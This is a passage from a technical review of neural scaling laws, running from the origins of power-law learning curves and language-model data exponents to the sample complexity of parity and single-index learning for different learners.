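The factor of four raises the exponent for ImageNet, where d is about 50, from 0.02 to 0.08, which is within the range Hestness and colleagues measured. Halving the error then takes about 5,800 times as much data instead of 10^15 times as much.

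To test the formula, Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate a randomly chosen network whose number of inputs they could vary. The exponents followed 4/d. On standard image datasets, the relation between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear. The surface account and the kernel account are related, because the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface decline at a rate that depends on d.

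### Power laws without unequal frequencies

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that test error can fall as a power law even when the training data contain no power law. The data were random walks on a network of 8,192 points, in which every pair of points was equally likely to be linked and each point had about 13 neighbours. At each step, the walk moved to one of the current point's neighbours, all equally likely. Nothing in these walks follows a power law. No small group of points dominates, and there is no long tail of rare steps.

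When two-layer transformers were trained to predict the next step in walks on a network, their test loss fell as a power law in the number of steps in the training data, with an average exponent of 0.749. The power-law fit had about one twenty-fourth of the mean squared error of the best exponential fit. Results were similar for walks on a network with a few highly connected points, where the number of links per point does follow a power law.

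This disproves the claim that a power-law learning curve always requires power-law data, but it is less of a problem for Hutter's model than it may seem. The next step of a walk is random, so the learner has to estimate probabilities. An estimate from n observations is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of that amount. Barkeshli and colleagues note that a learner that simply counts steps would therefore have an excess loss proportional to 1/n. Hutter found the same when he added noise to his labels. With a graded penalty, even a finite list of equally frequent items then gives an excess loss that falls as 1/n instead of exponentially.

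This argument doesn't explain why the transformers' exponent was 0.749 instead of 1. Part of the reason may be that each walk was used only once in training, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps. Some of the loss may therefore come from incomplete training instead of a lack of examples.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) describe how loss can fall as a power law in a network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each input. They trained a small model to compress and reconstruct data with many more features than its width. If the model stores only the most frequent features, its loss follows a power law only when the feature frequencies do. If it stores all of them, their representations have to overlap. The average squared overlap between two random directions in w dimensions is 1/w, so the loss falls as about 1/w. Liu and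 colleagues found this 1/w decline whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or in a straight line.

The horizontal axis of their curves is width, and the model received fresh data until it stopped improving, so these are not learning curves in the sense used here. They show that one of the power laws seen in language models need not come from word frequencies, but they don't show how error depends on n. Liu and colleagues also compared the prediction with language models, and the fitted width exponent was 0.91, close to 1. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that such a match does not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network.

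### One curve, several causes

Novikov makes this objection in general. He derives the same type of curve from differences between situations, between learners and between the components of an optimisation problem. In each case, many exponentials with different rates add up to something close to a power law. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common family of distributions for positive numbers, the average of e^(−rt) over all rates r is exactly

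(1 + θt)^(−q),

where θ and q describe the spread of the rates. For large t this is a power law with exponent q. Novikov applies the formula to training steps, but the algebra is the same if t is the number of examples. He concludes that an observed curve does not reveal the internal structure of the system that produced it.

An exponent of 0.5, for example, could arise in any of these ways:

| Account | What the exponent depends on | Exponent | Value that gives 0.5 |
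|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items, skills or layered rules | Frequencies ∝ k^(−(1+a)) | a/(1+a) | a = 1 |
| Kernel regression | Eigenvalues ∝ i^(−(1+a)) | a | a = 0.5 |
| Smooth target on a surface | Dimension d | About 4/d | d = 8 |
| Mixture of exponential rates | Gamma distribution with shape q | q | q = 0.5 |

Researchers still infer causes from exponents. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a fitted data exponent of about 0.54 for models of molecules and treats it as evidence that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Under the 4/d formula, the dimension would be about 7. But skills with frequencies proportional to k^(−2.17) would give the same exponent, so the curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

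Experiments that change one ingredient at a time are more informative. Bahri and colleagues merged image classes into broader ones, which changed the labels but not the images, and the exponent stayed the same. Changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect on the exponent. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels, which fits the surface account but doesn't exclude the others. In the Random Hierarchy Model, changing the rule frequencies changed the exponent as predicted. Researchers can't vary the skills in natural images or text as cleanly because they don't have a list of them.

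### When the decay is exponential

In Hutter's model, the error eventually falls exponentially if the list is finite and the labels have no noise. According to Novikov, learning curves can also be exponential when there is a gap between the classes, or when someone selects the training examples instead of drawing them at random.

A gap helps because a learner can be somewhat wrong about the boundary between classes without misclassifying anything. Suppose 60% of the labels for some kind of input are "yes", and the learner predicts whichever label it has seen more often. It predicts correctly as long as its estimate of the 60% is above 50%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. With 100 examples, it picks the wrong label about 2% of the time. With 1,000, this happens less than once in 100 million cases, while the average squared error of the estimate falls only tenfold, from 0.0024 to 0.00024.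 So the same learner's error falls exponentially when measured by the share of wrong decisions, but as a power law when the penalty depends on how far off the estimate is. If the source also contained inputs with "yes" shares arbitrarily close to 50%, the learner would remain unreliable on some of them however many examples it had, and the share of wrong decisions could fall as a power law too.

Selecting examples helps because most random examples add little information. A learner estimating a threshold on a line has an average error of about 1/(2n) after n random examples. If it can instead request the label at the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie, each answer halves that interval, and the average error is 2^(−n)/4. After 20 examples, the error is about 2.4% with random examples and about 0.00002% with selected ones. Selecting examples this way requires someone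 who can label any input on request.

Discarding repetitive examples can also steepen the curve. Zou and colleagues note that this can make rare patterns less dominant and so raise the exponent. In Hutter's model with a = 1, a training set that contains each of the 1,000 most frequent items once leaves an error of 0.06%, compared with 2.2% for 1,000 random examples. With this selection, error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. If each item is half as frequent as the one before, selection changes the curve from 1/n to the exponential 2^(−n).

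The reduction applies only to the number of examples used for training, not to the number collected. With a = 1, the thousandth most common item appears about once in 1.6 million random examples. If each item is instead half as frequent as the one before, finding the twentieth takes about a million random examples.

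## What sets the rate at which language models improve with more text?

Researchers measured exponents for language models years before any theory could predict them. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large portions of datasets from four fields, using about 50 years of processor time. The table gives the exponents of the resulting power laws. A token is a word or a piece of one.

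| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next word | Test loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Test loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Recognising images | Share of wrong labels | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

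A language model's test loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each next word, averaged over text kept out of training. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, on that word. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Changing the network hardly changed the exponents. Two quite different word models had exponents within about 1% of each other. A different training method lowered the whole curve for character models by about 5% but left the exponent almost the same. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs shift the curve down without making it steeper. The measure of error affects the exponent more. The same image networks had an exponent of 0.309 when only their first guess counted, and 0.488 when any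 of their top five guesses could be right.

An exponent describes the effect of data only if the network is data-limited, meaning that a lack of examples, rather than its size or training time, keeps its error from falling. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million weights improved until about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues therefore searched for the best network size at every training-set size and drew the curve through the best results. In translation, the error curves of two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 and levelled off at a floor, whereas the curve through the best results had an exponent of 0.128 and no visible floor.

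In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a data exponent of about 0.095 for transformers. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported 0.28 in 2022 for their Chinchilla models. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because Kaplan's group fitted a power law to the whole loss and Hoffmann's group fitted one to the loss above an estimated floor. Hoffmann's group also corrected Kaplan's advice to put most of any extra computing power into model size, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. A 2024 replication refitted Hoffmann's results and corrected the data exponent to 0.37, according to Liu and Gore (2026) in *Neural Scaling Universality*. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 12 times as much text at an exponent of 0.28 and 6.5 times as much at 0.37.

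### A threshold for each level of context

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a deep network that predicts the label learns all the layers at about the same training-set size. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) hid the label and trained networks to predict the last symbol of each input from the symbols before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. They found that networks learn this task in steps.

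Inputs of 16 symbols can be built by four layers of rules, with 32 symbols per layer and eight possible pairs for each symbol. Context is useful here because only 256 of the 1,024 conceivable pairs occur. If every pair occurred equally often, the earlier symbols would not help predict the last one.

The last symbol and its neighbour belong to the same pair. The two symbols before them share only a grandparent with the last symbol, and the four before those only a great-grandparent. Each further level adds two random choices among eight pairs, one on either side of the common ancestor, and together they make the correlation eight times weaker. Sampling noise shrinks as 1/√n, so a correlation eight times weaker takes 64 times as much data to detect. With m pairs for each of v symbols, the threshold for level ℓ is about

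v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v),

except at the first level, where the network simply memorises the m·v pairs.

| Levels of context | Earlier symbols in use | Approximate n | Excess loss relative to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1/16 |
| 4 | 15 | 89 million | 1/64 |

Only a quarter of the conceivable pairs are allowed, so each further level of context rules out about three quarters of the remaining wrong candidates and cuts the excess loss by a factor of four. From the second level on, each such cut takes 64 times as much data. A line through the steps is therefore a power law with exponent ln 4/ln 64, or 1/3, even though the rules in this example are all equally common.

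Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart found in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* that unequal rule frequencies set the exponent in classification but only smooth the steps in the loss curve for next-symbol prediction. Networks learn common pairs before rare ones, so the loss approaches its first plateau along a power law with Hutter's exponent, a/(1+a). But successive levels are still a factor of m² apart, and each still removes the same share of the excess loss, so the overall exponent stays at 1/3.

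Transformers trained on this task followed the predicted slope for every set of rule frequencies tested, from equal frequencies to the extreme case in which only one rule in each bottom-level rule set is ever used. The frequencies changed the floor but not the slope, which is evidence against explaining the exponents of language models by Zipf's law alone, at least if natural language resembles the layered model in this respect.

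### From the statistics of text to an exponent

Nobody has a complete list of the rules that generate English, so nobody can calculate its thresholds this way. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rules with two measurable properties of a text. In its theory, n is the number of tokens in the training text, and k is a distance or a context length, also in tokens.

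One property is how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, count how often the second follows the first k places later, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table falls as k^(−β). Counts from n tokens have a sampling error of about 1/√n, so the pattern stands out once k^(−β) is larger than that, apart from constants. This requires n to be at least of order k^(2β). Solving for k gives the horizon, which is the longest context from which the model can benefit:

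k* ∝ n^(1/(2β)).

The other property is how much uncertainty about the next token remains for someone who knows the preceding k tokens and all the true probabilities. This is the lowest loss any model could reach with that much context. As k grows, the gap between this loss and its floor shrinks as k^(−γ).

Suppose that a model makes full use of the context within its horizon and no use of anything beyond it. Its excess loss is then the remaining uncertainty at k*, and substituting the horizon gives

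excess loss ∝ (n^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = n^(−γ/(2β)).

The layered example fits this formula. Each level doubles the context, requires 64 times the data and cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so 2β = 6 and γ = 2. The exponent γ/(2β) is therefore 2/6 = 1/3, as before.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the model makes full use of the available context. Learning how to use distant tokens is harder than detecting that they matter, and it also takes data. If the loss from poor use of the available context falls more slowly than n^(−γ/(2β)), that slower rate determines the curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences. They checked the assumption for a transformer modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. For each context length up to 12 tokens, they looked only at training sets at least ten times larger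 than the threshold, and found that the loss approached its limit faster than the formula's overall rate.

### The prediction against trained models

The researchers used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
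| Decay of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to eight points of the measured curve (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Text needed to halve the excess loss, as predicted | 42 times | 136 times |

For TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the excess loss. Because the exponents are uncertain, halving the excess loss for WikiText could take anywhere from 65 to 390 times as much text.

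To keep performance limited by the amount of training text, the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each training-set size and checked whether larger models did better. A transformer with about 98 million weights was large enough for TinyStories. For WikiText, they also tried models with 274 million and 600 million weights.

Counting pairs of tokens gave β, but counting can't give γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 550 billion different three-token contexts. The estimate of γ instead uses the loss of trained models at each context length. This loss is an upper bound on the true uncertainty, and at short contexts it hardly changes once n is large. The theory has no adjustable parameters, but one of its two inputs comes from the same kind of network whose learning curve it predicts. Other model designs, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent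 values of γ, so γ does seem to be a property of the text. The WikiText value is less certain, because its central estimate uses three context lengths.

A more demanding test compares the loss curves at different context lengths. According to the theory, the curve at a context of 16 tokens has the same shape as the curve at 4 tokens, but for TinyStories it is 64% as high and stretched over 11.5 times as much text. Multiplying the loss at each context length k by k^γ and dividing the amount of text n by k^(2β) should therefore make all the curves coincide. They did so closely for both collections, and moving β or γ outside a limited range made the match visibly worse.

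A transformer modelled on Meta's LLaMA was an exception. Its curves coincided best at a β of about 0.65, for which the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but its overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. The researchers have no explanation for the discrepancy.

Even with the largest training sets, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If the horizon is 30 tokens at 100 million tokens of text and β stays at 0.94, the horizon would be about 14,000 tokens at 10 trillion. But in WikiText the correlations already decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and a different β would change the predicted exponent.

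### One exponent for every text?

Liu and Gore hypothesize that the excess loss of a large, well-trained transformer is the sum of three terms, proportional to n^(−1/3), 1/width and 1/depth. Under this hypothesis, the choice of text and the details of the design change only the coefficients of these terms, so the text doesn't affect the exponent.

One explanation for the one-third exponent is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more certain of its predictions, the gradient used to adjust its weights shrinks as a power law, so each training step reduces the loss by less than the one before. The loss then falls in proportion to the inverse cube root of training time, largely regardless of the data. Large language models mostly see each token once, so more text also means more training steps, and the same exponent appears when the loss is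 plotted against n, the amount of training text.

The evidence for a one-third law comes mainly from existing models. Pythia is a public family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time in four of them and found values from 0.31 to 0.37. The two published data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. A third family, Farseer, also fits a one-third law. Liu and Gore accept that values of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with early training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, but suggest that the one-third law takes over once predictions become sharply peaked.

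Neither side's measurements settle the matter. Pythia's curves track loss during training, so a slow fall may come from too few steps instead of too little text. The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText avoid this problem, but the researchers fitted straight lines to the loss without subtracting a floor, which can make a steep power law look shallow. For example, suppose the loss has a floor of 1.7 and an excess of 2 that shrinks as n^(−1/3). Ten times the text lowers the loss from 3.7 to 2.63, which looks like an exponent of 0.15 if one ignores the floor. The next tenfold increase gives an apparent exponent of 0.09. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent drifts from about 0.186 over the first five points to 0.162 over twelve. But Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also expect some such slowdown when the horizon nears the end of the model's context window, so the drift does not show which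 explanation is right.

An exponent of 1/3 would not by itself confirm the softmax account either. The layered task with 32 symbols gets that exponent from its vocabulary and rules, and with 64 symbols the same formula gives 1/2. So we can't tell which theory is right from the transformers that followed the predicted slope on that task.

A better experiment would train one type of model on several texts with very different values of γ/(2β). The models would have to be data-limited at every n, and the training sets would have to grow until the predictions were sharply peaked. The curves of excess loss would keep different slopes if the text sets the exponent, but would all approach a slope of 1/3 and differ only in height if the exponent is universal. Over a thousandfold increase in text, exponents of 0.141, 0.185 and 1/3 leave 38%, 28% and 10% of the excess loss. The predictions for TinyStories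 and WikiText are therefore fairly close to each other, but either would be easy to distinguish from 1/3 if the floor is known accurately. Varying the number of passes over a fixed text would show separately how much of the loss comes from too little training.

### Fixed text and ample computing power

Liu and Gore conclude that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, may be limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of new text. If so, reusing text would help, and experiments support this for a few passes. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on new text, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts. After that, extra computing power quickly becomes less useful, and new text becomes more useful.

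How soon the gains run out depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and computing power is unlimited. A model that makes many passes over a small text tends to overfit, memorising that text and getting worse at predicting anything else. With stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, the loss kept falling as the models grew. It followed a power law in the number of weights, so the researchers could extrapolate to the loss of an infinitely large model. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of several independently trained models, gave an even lower limiting loss.

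With 200 million tokens, the best combination reached a loss that the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. A single model one eighth the size of the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and takes less computation to run. When Kim and colleagues applied their methods to further training on mathematical text, they reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

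Kim and colleagues predict that the fivefold saving persists for larger amounts of text, which would leave the exponent unchanged. The saving would lower the excess loss at a given n by about 26% if the exponent is 0.185 and by 42% if it is 1/3. That is a large gain, but at an exponent of 0.185, halving the excess loss takes 42 times as much text.

Developers of large models had little reason to use these methods while new text was plentiful. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) explains that a model which sees each token once does about as well on new text as on its training text, so there is little overfitting to prevent. It reports that, with 100 million unique tokens, ensembling and a better way of transferring training settings between model sizes bring further improvements.

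### The faster fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that seem at first to contradict such slow power laws. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published an analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, by release date. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

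This plot shows a trend over calendar time, not a learning curve. Its horizontal axis doesn't show how much text each model trained on, and companies usually change model size, computing power, text and training methods between releases, so the plot gives no data exponent to compare with 0.185 or 1/3. Steady growth along a single power law would also make the loss fall by less each year. For example, if the amount of text grew tenfold every year and the exponent were 0.185, each year would remove 35% of the remaining excess loss. For the fall to speed up, resources must have grown faster than before, or the newer models must lie on a better curve.

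In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to much larger training runs. The commenter treats this as the leading explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded in December with his own company's record. The loss in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time. It covers only pretraining, not the later reinforcement learning in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses part of what makes newer models more capable.

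Better text can account for much of the improvement in language models over the years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of text collections and model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest computing budget, newer text improved the models as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared the models on question-answering tests because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different collections. A learning curve describes training on examples from a single source, so a developer who switches to better text moves to a different curve, even if n stays the same.

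## Does the required number of examples depend on the task or on the learner?

It is hard to tell whether language models need so much text because English is complicated or because gradient descent makes poor use of it. The parity task is simple enough to separate these explanations. Each input is a row of d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The learner is not told which k bits count. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare the task to a light bulb with d switches, only k of which work, and those k always toggle the bulb.

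For the same task, four numbers can be very different: how many examples are enough to determine the answer, how many a fast algorithm needs to find it, how many gradient descent needs with a given network, and how many it needs if that network has already been trained on other data.

### Enough information, and enough time

With k = 4 hidden bits out of d = 101, there are about 4.1 million possible sets. Any two sets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 29 examples, 0.008 wrong sets remain on average, and a learner that checks every set almost certainly finds the right one. In general, about k·log₂(d) examples are enough, which is 27 here, plus a few more if the risk of failure has to be small.

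A computer can check four million sets in moments. But with 20 hidden bits there are 7 × 10^20 sets, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 21,000 years, even though 76 examples are enough to determine the answer.

Algebra avoids this problem. Each bit gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that slightly more than d examples are enough. With d = 101 bits and 108 examples, elimination succeeds more than 99% of the time for any k, and it takes roughly a million elementary operations.

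Elimination only works if the labels are clean. If 5% of them are wrong, the chance that all 108 equations are correct is 0.4%, and a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. Searching through all the sets still works, since the learner can pick the set that fits best. According to Edelman and colleagues, researchers believe that any method that tolerates a constant share of wrong labels needs computing time that grows as d^(ck), for some constant c, which would not be much faster than trying every set.

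### Why gradient descent gets so little signal

Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it works best when a partly correct rule predicts better than a wrong one. In parity, a rule that uses only three of the four hidden bits predicts no better than chance, because the fourth bit flips the label half the time.

A faint signal still exists. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the four hidden bits. Suppose that at the start of training a hidden unit adds up all 101 bits and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The first gradient for its weight on a given bit depends on the average of label times bit, where only inputs with a positive sum contribute. Label times bit is the product of the three other hidden bits if the bit is one of the four, and a product of five bits otherwise. Both products are slightly correlated with the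 sign of the sum. By the formulas Edelman and colleagues use, the average is about 0.0004 in size for a hidden bit and 0.00001 for any other.

The gradient therefore does distinguish the hidden bits, but estimating it from n examples gives a sampling error of about 0.7/√n, which falls to the size of the signal at about 3 million examples. Each additional hidden bit shrinks the signal by a factor of order √d and so multiplies the number of examples needed by about d. This is why *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), by Boaz Barak and colleagues, finds that the initial gradient reveals the hidden bits from about d^(k−1) examples.

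Proving that the whole network then learns the task is harder. The proof in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* uses on the order of d^(k+1) examples and d training steps. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, reduced this to about d^(k−1) examples and k·log(d) steps. Each of their hidden units raises its weighted sum to the kth power, so the designer has to know k to build the network. With k = 4, the gradient involves a third power, which contains no product of five different bits, so the average gradient for an irrelevant bit is exactly zero. Training ignores gradients below a cut-off, moves all other weights by equal amounts, and steadily shrinks the weights, which removes the irrelevant ones.

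The usual argument that d^(k−1) is a limit for gradient descent in general treats a gradient as an average over the data, known only to some precision τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that at most about 1/τ² of the 2^d possible parities can noticeably affect one such average. If k is not restricted, a learner that uses only such averages therefore needs exponentially many of them, or exponentially fine precision.

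For k hidden bits, Edelman and colleagues turn this into a bound on the product of four numbers: weights, training steps, examples per gradient, and random restarts. If the product is too small compared with the number of possible sets of k bits, some parity has no effect on training. Increasing one of the four can make up for a shortage of another.

The argument assumes that the errors in the gradient are the worst possible for their size, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that real sampling errors are not. With a sufficiently contrived network and starting weights, stochastic gradient descent can therefore learn any parity by carrying out Gaussian elimination through its training steps. The barrier applies to ordinary networks, but not to every form of gradient descent.

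### Wider networks and repeated examples

Edelman and colleagues used about 200,000 training runs to test how far width can replace data. They trained two-layer networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units on 3 or 4 hidden bits out of 50 to 300, with training sets of 100 to a million examples. Each run had up to 100,000 steps of 32 examples, so networks with small training sets saw the same examples many times. Wide networks often reached perfect accuracy from far fewer than d^k different examples. At a fixed training-set size, adding units only helped.

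They attribute this to luck. Each hidden unit starts with different random weights, and a few happen to start closer to the answer and need less data. The effect is easiest to calculate if each unit starts with nonzero weights on only s of the d input bits. When k = 4, starting with 20 bits instead of all 101 reduces the number of examples needed about 130-fold, but the network needs about 650 times as many units so that some unit's 20 bits include all four hidden bits.

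*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks of fixed size that reuse their examples can, at best, learn a parity of k values in an input of length d from about d^(k/2) examples. It uses these estimates to explain why supervised fine-tuning failed on parities of three earlier values when the number of examples was only proportional to the input length. Parities of two should be learnable from about that many.

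| Learner, d = 101 | Formula | 4 hidden bits | 8 hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through all sets | About k·log₂(d) | 29 | 45 |
| Gaussian elimination, clean labels | Slightly more than d | 108 | 108 |
| Ordinary network, examples reused (conjecture) | d^(k/2) | 10,000 | 10^8 |
| Ordinary network, each example used once | d^(k−1) | 1 million | 10^14 |
| Lazy network or other fixed kernel | d^k | 100 million | 10^16 |

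The figures for networks omit constants and logarithmic factors, but the differences are so large that "the sample complexity of parity" means little unless one names the learner.

### Three exponents that predict the cost

Parity is an extreme case, and theorists have looked for a number that measures how hard other tasks are to learn. Much of this work uses single-index models. An input consists of d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label depends only on z, a weighted sum of them, scaled to have variance 1. Learning the task means finding the weights. A search through all possible weights would need on the order of d examples.

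Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. It measures how flat the loss is where training starts. Let m be the correlation between the learner's weights and the true ones, which is about 1/√d for random starting weights. The information exponent p is the power of m in the first nonconstant term when the average loss is expanded around m = 0. With a squared penalty, p is also the lowest degree of any polynomial in z that correlates with the label.

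The label z³ − 3z has p = 3. Since z⁴ averages 3 and z² averages 1, the label times z averages 3 − 3 = 0, so a straight line doesn't help predict the label. A quadratic doesn't help either, because the label changes sign with z but z² does not. The label times z³ averages 15 − 9 = 6, so the first useful degree is 3. The plain cube z³ has p = 1, because its product with z averages 3.

The slope of the loss is proportional to m^(p−1), which is about d^(−(p−1)/2) at a random start, so detecting the slope takes about d^(p−1) examples. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this for training that uses each example once. Up to logarithmic factors, training needs d examples for p = 1, d·log(d) for p = 2, and d^(p−1) for p of 3 or more. With d = 1,000, z³ (p = 1) takes on the order of a thousand examples and z³ − 3z (p = 3) about a million. When p is 2 or more, the initial search uses nearly all the examples.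 Once m is clearly above zero, the rest of the descent takes on the order of d examples, so error stays high over most of the range of n and then falls quickly.

The need for those million examples comes from the method. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) allow the learner to transform the labels first. They define the generative exponent q as the smallest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. For z³ − 3z, the learner can replace every label between −2 and 2 with zero. The remaining labels come from inputs with z above 2 or below −2, where the label always has the same sign as z. The new label therefore correlates with z, and q = 1. About 95% of the labels become zero, but on the order of d examples are now enough.

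Some tasks have no information exponent. If the label is z times independent noise with an average of zero, the average label is zero for every z, so no polynomial in z correlates with the label. Squaring the labels removes the sign of the noise and gives q = 2.

Fast algorithms need about d^(q/2) examples when q is above 2, and on the order of d otherwise. Damian and colleagues prove this lower limit for algorithms that use averages of any function of input and label, and they give a fast method that matches it. For algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, the limit depends on an unproved conjecture. For one known label rule with p = q = 4, fast algorithms need about d² examples, or a million at d = 1,000, although on the order of a thousand contain enough information to determine the answer.

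Reusing examples can bring gradient descent closer to this limit. With squared loss, the gradient from a new example contains the label only to the first power, so the step adds a multiple of label times input to the weights. When the same example is used again, the network's output on it already depends on the label, so the next gradient contains higher powers of the label, much as if the label had been transformed. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that, when q is at least 2, a form of gradient-based network training needs only about d^(q/2) examples, which matches the lower limit. If only K of the d true weights are non-zero, and K is well below √d, about K^q examples are enough.

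Transforming the labels doesn't help with yes-or-no tasks, because any transformation of two values only renames them, so p and q are equal. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can open a large gap between the number of examples that is enough in principle and the number that fast algorithms need, even when the task looks easy from its generative exponent.

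For inputs made of bits, the corresponding measure is the leap, which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced. Write the target as a sum of products of bits, and arrange the products so that each introduces as few new bits as possible. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product has to introduce at once. The target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

has a leap of 1, because every product adds one bit to those before it. Without the two middle terms, the leap is 3. The last term alone is a parity of four bits, with a leap of 4.

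Kou and colleagues put the number of examples needed for one-pass training at about d^(leap−1), and never below order d. With d = 101, this is on the order of 100 examples for the full sum, 10,000 for the sum without its middle terms, and a million for the parity. All three targets depend on the same four bits, but they differ in whether learning one bit makes the next one detectable. The same property distinguishes the Random Hierarchy Model from its altered version, in which single groups of symbols carry no information about the label. The leap theory also has a gap, because Abbe and colleagues proved the lower limit for bits but assumed normally distributed inputs when proving that gradient descent succeeds.

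### The ±1 perceptron

For the perceptron with weights of ±1, the gap is much smaller but has been harder to explain. Above α = 1.249 examples per weight, the examples determine the teacher. The best-known fast method is message passing, which estimates how likely each weight is to be +1, compares the resulting predictions with the labels, and repeatedly corrects the estimates. Barbier and colleagues calculate that it finds the teacher only above α = 1.493.

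Researchers did not always distinguish the number of examples a task requires from the number a particular learner needs. In *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses*, Baldassi (2012) wrote that the optimal method needs about 1.245 examples per weight and treated that method as equivalent to a form of message passing.

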